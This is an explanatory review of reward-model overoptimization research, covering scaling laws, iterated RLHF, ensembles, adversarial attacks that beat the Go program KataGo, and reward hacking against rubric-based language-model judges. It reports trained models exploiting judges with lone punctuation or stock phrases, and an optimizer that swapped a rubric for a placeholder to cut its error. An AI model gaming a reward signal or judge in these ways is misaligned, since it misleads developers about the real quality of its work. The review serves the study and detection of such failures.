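Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the average gain in gold score over the starting model. Then

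best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each proxy and method. Roughly, α is how much each step of optimization helps at first, and β is how quickly the benefit wears off.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* settled on its best-of-n formula using results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. The formula then predicted the results well when the experiment was extended to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, since the formula was chosen before the new results existed.

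The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α/(2β).

The breaking point is therefore at α²/(4β²) nats, and the gain there is α²/(4β). (By the formula, the highest gold score occurs at d = α/(2β), but a caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the score itself.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.12 for best-of-n, and gold scores measured in standard deviations, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. The gain at the peak is 0.75 standard deviations. If a better proxy lowered β to 0.09, the peak would move to 11.1 nats, or n of about 180,000, and the gain would be 1.0.

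The peak is very flat. With the original values, the gain is 0.71 at n = 100 and 0.70 at n = 60,000, staying within about 0.05 of its maximum while n grows 600-fold. It would return to zero only at 25 nats, which requires about 200 billion samples per response. A gold model can score enough outputs to locate such a peak, but human labelers would struggle. If the gold scores of individual outputs had a standard deviation of 1 and labelers always preferred the higher-scoring output, they would prefer outputs at the peak to those at n = 60,000 about 51.5% of the time. Distinguishing this from an even split would take more than 4,000 comparisons. A developer using best-of-n may therefore be unable to locate the breaking point accurately enough to tell whether new data moved it.

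Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length is always good, and the optimizer will produce answers far longer than anyone wants. Independent, normally distributed errors would not have produced a downturn. The researchers' account fits the missing-data explanation, but they inferred it from the shape of the curves and did not test it separately.

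The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, although one might expect a more capable model to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger model gained less from optimization because its responses were better to begin with.

### More comparisons and larger reward models

With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, larger proxies overoptimized less, and α and β changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also improved the gold scores, though less regularly. Both results would be expected if the proxies are imperfect copies of an existing function. They also show that data is not the only limit, since a proxy can be too small to represent the function well.

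With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 per comparison. The average loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.684, so the improvement at 8,000 came from the new comparisons rather than the additional training.

A developer who tried 500, 1,000 and 1,500 comparisons in this setting would have seen no progress and might have decided that the concept couldn't be learned. But the threshold of 2,000 is probably specific to the set-up. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to start improving, and the researchers mention that some of their other internal findings conflict with this result.

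### Fresh labels on the optimized outputs

If the proxy fails because optimization leads to unfamiliar outputs, the natural remedy is to label some of those outputs and fit a new proxy. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts for this. Suppose k rounds of reinforcement learning each cover a distance of d/k, and every new proxy has the same α and β. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

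R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This curve peaks k times as far out and k times as high as before, so four rounds would quadruple the best attainable gain. The researchers say this can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they did not test it.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of humans to give the feedback. In each round, the current language model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. The gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers fitted a new proxy and optimized against it. They ran four rounds and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

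In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats of KL and became negative, which on the paper's scale means the responses were worse than before optimization. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL, as long as the researchers restarted from the original language model each round. The best results came from fitting each proxy to all the comparisons collected so far, 4,000 by the fourth round.

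Some of that improvement is due to having more data, but the collapse also disappeared when the researchers fitted each proxy only to the newest 1,000 comparisons. The number of labels and their source were the same as in the first round, and only the outputs being labelled had changed. This is fairly direct evidence for the missing-data explanation in this setting, because labelling newer outputs fixed most of the problem.

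This result also matters for interpreting experiments with people. To test whether ordinary labelers are less reliable than experts, developers would have to give both groups the same outputs. If they instead ask experts to label optimized outputs, and compare the new reward model with one fitted to ordinary labels on ordinary outputs, they change both the labelers and the outputs. The new model may then withstand more optimization pressure even if the ordinary labelers were reliable, since changing the outputs was enough to produce that improvement in this experiment.

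The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four. Every case in this experiment has a right answer, so the plateau can't be explained by cases that lack one, as a developer might explain it with human labelers. The gains probably levelled off because the proxies had only 70 million parameters, a hundredth of the gold model's size. Proxies with 160 million parameters did better, especially when the researchers combined the proxies from several rounds. But even the larger proxies were small by current standards, and four rounds may be too few to tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

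Fresh labels did not help much when the researchers continued from an overoptimized language model instead of restarting. In the third and fourth rounds of these runs, the average gold score did not rise above zero. The researchers think this happened because the model's outputs had become too uniform for further training to improve them. So a system can remain bad after its reward model has improved, and developers would underestimate the reward model if they judged it by that system. The study also isn't a fair test of the formula for k rounds, because the formula assumes that each round stops early and the next continues from there.

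### How much optimization a given amount of data supports

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They claim that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence in nats. More optimization helps until K reaches about log M, and after that only more data can help.

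Their theory treats responses as entries in a very long list. The true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no way of using the data can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Two separate limits produce this bound. First, moving K nats away from random choice can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), even for someone who knows every reward. Second, the data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other response. So the best one can do is pick the best of roughly 2pM responses, and the highest of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

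The limit from the data stops being the tighter one only when M reaches (e^K − 1)/(2p). This number grows very fast.

| Optimization pressure | Best-of-n with the same KL | Comparisons needed if p = 1 | Comparisons needed if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | n ≈ 400 | 74 | 7,400 |
| 10 nats | n ≈ 60,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 15 nats | n ≈ 8.9 million | 1.6 million | 160 million |
| 20 nats | n ≈ 1.3 billion | 240 million | 24 billion |

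Reaching 10 nats takes at least about 11,000/p comparisons, and reaching 20 takes at least about 240 million/p. The paper proves that such gains are attainable using a design that compares every pair within a fixed set of responses, which needs about 240 million/p² comparisons for 10 nats. Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of 64,832 comparisons would support at most 11.8 nats if p were 1 and 7.2 nats if p were 0.01. If p were 0.01, reaching 20 nats would take at least about 24 billion comparisons, or about 200,000 years of full-time work at a minute per comparison.

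If this is right, a target can be definable and still seem impossible to learn, however much data is collected. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful pressure by only log 2, or about 0.7 nats, so a developer may not notice the breaking point moving even when a lack of data is the only problem.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and measured the best gold score that each proxy reached on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M fit the results with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for a line in M.

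A line in log M fitted that proxy almost as well, with an R² of 0.990. With noisy labels, it fitted slightly better than √log M (0.954 against 0.951). For the larger proxies, √log M fitted better by a statistically significant margin. The two formulas barely differ within the range tested, and both predict slow progress beyond it. Increasing M another thousandfold, to 300 million comparisons, would add 0.85 times the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons according to √log M, and 1.1 times according to log M.

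The curve might partly reflect the variety of prompts or the amount of training, because both grew with the number of comparisons. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The researchers also updated each proxy once per 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed a single training step. Collecting one comparison for each of 300,000 different prompts might give considerably better results.

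The 10-nat and 20-nat figures also lie outside the tested range, since best-of-8,192 corresponds to about 8 nats. They depend on the theory, which relies heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent. Marklund and colleagues made a similar assumption when estimating how much a designer must communicate. Both assumptions are unrealistic. If a summary is bad because it invents a divorce, a summary that invents a bankruptcy is probably bad too, and a reward model can learn this without seeing every possible invention.

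The assumption that comparisons are informative only about the responses they include is not literally true. In the experiment, the proxies improved on random choice even though the test prompts, and presumably nearly all of the responses to them, were new. The proxies must therefore have generalized from one response to another. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well the data generalize, but nobody has measured p separately. They also fitted the slope and starting point of the line to the results, so a good fit supports the slow growth with M but not the specific numbers in the table.

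A simple invented case shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of four known scores, such as coherence, accuracy, coverage and concision, and only the three ratios between the weights are unknown. A well-chosen comparison with an exact label can halve a ratio's possible range, so seven comparisons per ratio, 21 in total, would narrow each range to less than a hundredth of its original width. The learned score would then be nearly right for every possible output, and by Wentworth's argument about small errors, even extreme optimization could do little harm. People's idea of a good summary probably lies between this case and a list of unrelated rewards. The number of comparisons needed for 20 nats could range from dozens to billions, depending on how much structure the concept has and how much of it the reward model can learn.

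The theory also doesn't predict overoptimization. In the paper's proof, each response's proxy score is its expected true reward given the data, and selecting harder for such a score never lowers the average true reward. The gain stops growing once K passes the limit set by the data. The gold score can fall only if the proxy gives unfamiliar outputs higher scores than the data justify, as Gao and colleagues' proxies apparently did. The bound limits how much anyone can gain from the comparisons, but a real reward model may break down well before reaching it.

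Aouad and colleagues used no human labels. They drew each label at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, so close pairs often received the "wrong" label, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The proxies still improved at roughly the same slow rate. This suggests that substantial disagreement between human labelers, like the 4–3 vote on the wedding post, need not stop a reward model from improving if an exact score underlies the votes.

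Developers could use such experiments as a baseline for human data. They could fit one proxy to human labels and another to gold labels on the same pairs, adding noise to the gold labels until they were as inconsistent as the human ones. If the proxy fitted to human labels stopped improving much earlier, too little data alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. The result still wouldn't prove that people's concept has no exact form, because the concept might just be harder to learn than the gold model.

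### Ensembles of reward models

Another way to investigate a breakdown is to fit several reward models to the same data. If their errors come from chance in training, the models should make different mistakes, and averaging their scores should remove many of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Helping or Herding?* on tasks that included Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. They used human labels and checked the results mainly with a larger reward model fitted to the same data, so they did not know the true target exactly. But the study isolates chance as a cause of error, because models with the same design and data can differ in no other way.

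They built 25 reward models for each task and model size, using different random seeds for the initial training on general text and for fitting to the preference data. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary outputs, but in best-of-16 sampling, two models with different initial training ranked different outputs first more than half the time. Since these models were fitted to the same labels, disagreement between reward models about an optimized output is weak evidence that the question has no answer.

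Averaging reward models helped somewhat. On the summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model of the largest size in the ensembles beat the unoptimized system 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models with different initial training won 90% of the time, and an ensemble of five with the same initial training won 87.3%. The ensembles also made overoptimization rarer under reinforcement learning but didn't eliminate it. Coste and colleagues had reported a more favourable result from an experiment with synthetic labels.

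Ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. Optimizing an assistant for helpfulness raised the share of answers containing a list to about half, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length. In that case, the preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, but optimization went far beyond anything the labelers had seen.

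The two cases seem to have somewhat different causes. The labelers apparently had no overall preference for lists, so the reward models probably extrapolated wrongly from something else, and labels on list-heavy answers should correct this. The preference for longer summaries could be a bias of the labelers, or the labelers may have reasonably preferred the longer of two short summaries and the models extended that preference too far. Asking people to judge the doubled summaries would help distinguish these two explanations. The ensemble can't distinguish them, because all its members learned from the same comparisons.

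Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles more efficient or more varied. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that averaging the proxies from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one when the proxies were small. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs that share one network between several scoring heads, average the models' parameters, or combine specialized sub-networks. None of these methods provides new information about outputs that nobody has labelled.

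Eisenstein and colleagues suggest measuring how far an output is from the training data instead of how much the models disagree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure, the distance from the original system's outputs in the reward model's internal representation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, outputs that exploited the score lay far from the original system's outputs, while normal optimized outputs did not. This would be expected if breakdowns happen where data are sparse, but GPT-4 labeled which outputs were exploits, so its errors may have influenced the result.

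### Go programs that keep losing to new attacks

In the experiments with gold models, the target is exact but complicated. The board game Go also has an exact target, but one simple enough to fit on a page. Two players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. A program can play as many games against itself as its developers' computing budget allows, and the rules determine who won each one. So neither unclear concepts nor bad labels can explain the program's mistakes.

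KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and searches ahead from them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that regularly beats it. The researchers trained this adversary only to win against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could consult. It otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring, which KataGo evaluates as safe until it is too late to save. The attack works even when KataGo examines 10 million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand.

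Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun training the program on positions from the ring attack, and the resulting versions defended well against the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against the December 2023 version, it won 65% of games with a slightly different ring. The developer added positions from the new attack to KataGo's training, and the researchers then trained an adversary that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. They also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

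For the next defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of its games against it, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type that language models use, and an adapted attacker won 78% of games.

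Winning at Go is not an open-ended concept, yet new exploits kept appearing after each repair, so new exploits alone don't show that a concept is open-ended. Most of these exploits were variations on the same ring, which people easily understand and can teach novices to defend against. The defended programs had seen many examples of the ring without learning the general idea. Even when a function exists, more examples of the same kind may therefore help little if the learner doesn't generalize from them as a person would.

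The defences had some effect. At 4,096 positions per move, the newly trained attacker won only 4% of games against the program from the nine-round experiment, and its results had stopped improving. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

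The Go experiments also differ from ordinary reward-model training because the researchers built the attackers specifically to find the program's mistakes. Best-of-n only picks from the original system's own outputs, and reinforcement learning may come across an exploit without any strategy for finding one. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can.

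## Experiments on language-model judges and rubrics

Instead of fitting a reward model, many developers now have a language model judge outputs against a rubric. An invented rubric for summaries of the wedding post might give 3 points for mentioning the fear of crying, 2 for mentioning the trouble with the bridal party, and 5 for making no claim that is absent from the post. The judge decides whether a summary meets each criterion, and the score is the share of the points it earns:

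R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. A summary that mentions the crying and invents nothing, but leaves out the bridal party, scores 0.8.

A reward model gives a single number for the whole text, so when the number is wrong it is hard to tell why. With a rubric, researchers can check each verdict separately. If a bad summary gets a high score, the judge may have credited it with something it doesn't do, or the verdicts may be right but the rubric omits something important, such as readability. Both can happen even if an exact function for "a good summary" exists, so neither supports the explanation that there is no fixed function. That explanation gains support only if the judge applies the criteria correctly, nobody can name a missing criterion, and competent judges still disagree about which summary is better.

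### When the judge misreads a criterion

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for misreadings by having several judges apply the same rubrics to the same answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and science questions, with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scoring the answers in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. The reference score came from the unanimous verdicts of three frontier models from different companies. Since the rubrics and answers were identical, any gap between the training judge's score and the reference score had to come from the judges.

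Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, showed about the same rise as the smaller model.

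These percentages may overstate how much the model had learned to exploit the judge, because the judge's random mistakes also produce new credits. Suppose a summarizer never changes, and its summaries always meet the same 30% of the criteria. The judge credits those every time, and also wrongly credits a random tenth of the others at each check. It then newly credits about 6% of all criteria at each check, all of them wrongly, although the summarizer has learned nothing. The share of new credits that are wrong can also rise because real improvement slows and produces fewer correct ones.

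The reference score is better evidence. In medicine with the weak judge, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the proxy score kept rising almost to the end. The same model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and lost 19% of its gain by step 450 (calculated from the paper's scores, although the paper reports a quarter). With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score rose until step 350 and then stayed roughly level. Better verdicts therefore seem to have delayed the breaking point, as the faulty-source explanation predicts, but some of the difference could be luck because each setting had only one training run.

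A language model also sorted all 53,447 wrong credits by type. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, as when a rubric asks for both of the bride's worries and the judge credits a summary that mentions only one. In 35% the judge credited something that the answer implied but never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the specific one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger judge, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

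### Mistakes that a model learns to exploit

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many language-model judges accept a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tried to predict which of these mistakes a model would learn to exploit. They used maths problems with whole-number answers so that a simple program could provide the reference verdicts. The program's verdicts matched a check by hand on 195 of 200 responses.

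Their prediction rests on the fact that training can reinforce an empty answer only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. The *exposure* of a type of answer is the expected number of answers of that type that the judge accepts per training step. With 256 responses per step, a type that makes up 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6.

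The original model almost never produced such answers (only 19 of its 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 types studied), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that included them. In the main experiment, a model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The first type it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but was the type the judge accepted most often in only 6.

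Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. They named the right exploit in nine, and each time it appeared within the predicted range of training steps. Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance therefore seems too strong for this setting. But Lyu and colleagues already had a list of the possible exploits and had made them common enough to matter, and a developer could not do either for unknown exploits.

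Models exploited the judges only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem, and a reward has more influence when few of the eight earn one. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

The more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to the hard problems and about 64% of answers to the easy ones, which correspond to weights of about 1.9 and 0.7. Optimization may therefore expose a judge's mistakes mainly where honest success is rare. But the two sets of problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

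Retraining a judge to be more accurate doesn't necessarily make it harder to exploit. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original, but it accepted a particular one-character answer on 63% of problems instead of 13%. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. Ordinary answers rarely consist of one character, so this mistake has little effect on accuracy measured on them.

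Another judge, xVerify, accepted each tested string on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it within 300 steps. Changing the judge can thus move the breaking point a long way, at least for these 14 types. Blocking one exploit at a time helped much less. In two runs, the researchers automatically rejected the type of answer that the model had exploited first in an earlier run. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, and then the model exploited another type. As in the Go experiments, a new exploit followed the repair even though the target is exact.

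### Whether a fixed bias can make the reference score fall

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed a larger breakdown than the one in the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini. They used the same judge to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Every 20 steps, that judge and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions outside the training data. For the largest model, the reference score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

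The reference judge isn't perfect, but Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge could not have produced this divergence, since such a bias "shifts its curve by a constant". That is true of a judge that scores every answer 5 points too low. But a judge that consistently penalizes long answers also has a fixed bias in the ordinary sense, and the effect on its scores grows if the answers get longer.

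Suppose true quality rises from 50 to 56 while answers grow from 2,000 to 6,000 characters. If the training judge adds 4 points per 1,000 characters and the reference judge deducts 4, the proxy score rises from 58 to 80 while the reference score falls from 42 to 32. The two curves look just like overoptimization, even though the answers have improved.

The researchers acknowledge that their test can't rule out that the reference judge's errors changed as the answers changed. By late in training, every answer to the science questions reached the length limit. The researchers also looked at the answers and found mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which makes a real decline likely. When they compared the model with versions that held up better, its answers fell furthest behind on criteria that required substance, such as comparisons and limitations. This comparison is weaker evidence,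 because a reference judge that overlooks facts buried in long answers would mark them down on the same criteria. Comparing early and late answers of similar length would help separate a real decline from judge error, as would having people grade a sample of both.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show by experiment that an unchanging bias in the training judge can make the curves diverge. They model a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. To make the bias visible, they added a known one to an ordinary judge's score:

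proxy score = judge's score + 0.5b

where b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers tried each on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, with a model of 4 billion parameters. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature while the judge's original score levelled off or fell.

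| Task and rewarded feature | Training step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means it was more common in unsuccessful responses. The model generally found a feature sooner if the feature already tended to appear in successful responses, presumably because rewarding those responses also made the feature more common. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern should concern developers, because a bias towards something that usually accompanies quality looks harmless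 in ordinary data.

The formula also limits the damage the bias can do. A response with the feature can beat the best response without it only if its original score is at most 0.5 lower, so at the highest proxy score the loss in original score can't exceed 0.5, however strong the optimization. Much smaller losses can still undo all the benefit of training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the added bias. After training with a bonus for self-praise it scored 36.1, and with a bonus for particular words it scored 44.4.

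Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation, without access to the original scores. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs, while two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Mahmoud and colleagues found a different signal in the trained model. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. Neither method fixes the judge, but either could help a developer stop training near the point of breakdown.

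### Randomly leaving out criteria

Yang, Guo and colleagues' own fix is to ignore a random subset of the rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, at each training step. They score all 16 answers to a question on the same reduced rubric, so the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion, such as opening with a list to seem well organized, then doesn't earn a reward at every step.

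On the science questions, the largest model's reference score peaked near step 200 with or without this method. With half the criteria left out, the score peaked at 69.8% and then fell 16.4 points, compared with a peak of 67.5% and a fall of 21.5 points with all the criteria. On the medical questions, the peaks were 31.5% with half the criteria left out and 31.2% with all of them. The method therefore reduced the decline without clearly moving the breaking point. This is unsurprising, because the reduced rubrics reward the same things on average as the full one, and leaving criteria out does not correct the judge's misreadings.

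Some of the smaller improvements may be due to chance. The researchers did two training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with half the criteria left out. The average reference scores late in training were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the only run that used the full rubric. The 8-billion-parameter model's gain on science questions was 7 points late in training, more than twice the difference between those two runs, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

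### When the rubric leaves something out

Even if a judge applies every criterion correctly, optimization can make answers worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model they had trained with the stronger judge. On 500 questions, the three reference models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. Both comparisons had a majority winner on 432 questions. The trained model won 373 of these (86%) with the rubric, but the original model won 355 (82%) without it.

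The reference models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. These are the average ratings without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and about 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Including more raised the total score by about 13 percentage points. If the trained model had violated every criterion about what to avoid, it would have lost only about 4 points compared with the original model. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about ignored attributes, except that the rubrics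 gave avoiding faults a small weight instead of ignoring it.

Many criteria also named specific facts that someone answering the question would have no reason to single out. In medicine, the original model satisfied about 75% of the criteria by weight when it could see them, and 25% when it couldn't. A model that can't see the criteria can improve its chances of satisfying them by mentioning more facts, which probably explains some of the extra length. Longer answers tended to satisfy more of the criteria about what to include, but the researchers did not train with differently weighted rubrics to test whether the rubrics caused the extra length.

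The comparison "without the rubric" also used written criteria. Its instructions listed five qualities to rate and specified that an answer with many items and several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared two written specifications, one of which explicitly penalized the kind of answer that the other encouraged. The result shows that the rubrics gave too little weight to avoiding false claims, which presumably matters to anyone who wants good medical answers. It doesn't establish how bad the longer answers were overall.

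Misreadings seem to have contributed more than omissions to the decline in overall quality in these experiments. With the rubrics unchanged, replacing the weak training judge with the stronger one made the decline less than half as large in medicine and about a fifth as large in science. The remaining decline could come from omissions or from the stronger judge's mistakes.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to find omissions in a rubric before training starts. A language model writes a response that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect. In one example, the rubric asks for the capital of France, and the response correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. If a separate check confirms the defect, another step revises the rubric to catch it, and a review makes sure the valid criteria are kept. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

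The researchers measured the rubrics' quality by how often the better of two responses scored higher. Averaged over nine test sets, this happened 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the gain didn't come from longer lists. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible defects instead of writing out defective responses.

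The revised rubrics also produced the best trained models in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the main results don't include proxy and reference scores over the course of training, so they don't show whether the revised rubrics allowed more optimization before a breakdown or just improved the answers at the amount of optimization tested. The researchers describe their results only as "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking.

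Accuracy levelled off after several rounds, which the paper interprets as convergence, but the model may also have run out of defects it could generate. A new attacker could still beat the Go program after nine rounds of defensive training. Developers could similarly test the finished rubrics by having a different and more capable model attack them.

### Faults that both judges share

Apart from the program that checks maths answers, the reference in nearly all of these experiments is another language model. Let Q be the true quality of an answer, S an error that both judges make, and A and B the errors that only the training judge and only the reference judge make. Then

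proxy score = Q + S + A

reference score = Q + S + B

and the gap between the scores is A − B. The shared error S cancels. If optimization makes answers sound more confident and both judges overrate confidence, both scores can rise while the answers get worse. A breakdown that appears in such an experiment may be real, but the absence of one is weak evidence that quality held up.

Mahmoud and colleagues provide some evidence that language models share errors. Each of their reference models agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. They also compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, which averages how well the verdicts match on passes and on failures. The models scored 79 to 81 out of 100. The two comparisons used different data and measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the models probably agree with each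 other more than with experts.

The stronger training judge scored about 80 in both fields, as high as the reference models. Some of the 15–28% of its new credits that all three reference models rejected may therefore have been correct. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, so it is safer to attribute its larger disagreements with the reference models to its own errors.

Shared errors are a particular problem when one model does several jobs. Wang and colleagues used the same model as the ordinary judge and as the judge that detects the added feature, so their experiment reveals the bias they planted but not the biases the ordinary judge already had. In the *Rubric Armor* experiments, one model ran all the agents that construct and revise the rubrics. If that model doesn't recognize that a medical claim is false, it is unlikely to plant the claim in a response or add a criterion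 against it.

Human labels are the obvious remedy, but developers rarely have enough of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an attempt to make a judge's ratings of software match those of senior engineers. The engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. A language model rated the other 39 after being adjusted until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, so most of the reference labels again came from a language model. Over six rounds of rewriting the rubric, the judge's agreement with these labels soon stopped improving. Without a comparison on repositories that engineers had rated, it is hard to tell whether the rubric or the labels prevented further improvement.

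Human labels don't protect against faults in the surrounding software either. In an early prototype, an automatic optimizer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, so the software entered a default of 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, and the system kept the placeholder as an improvement. In another case, a small but literal example of the faulty-source explanation, a single wrong label led an optimizer to delete correct legal rules so that its output would match the label.

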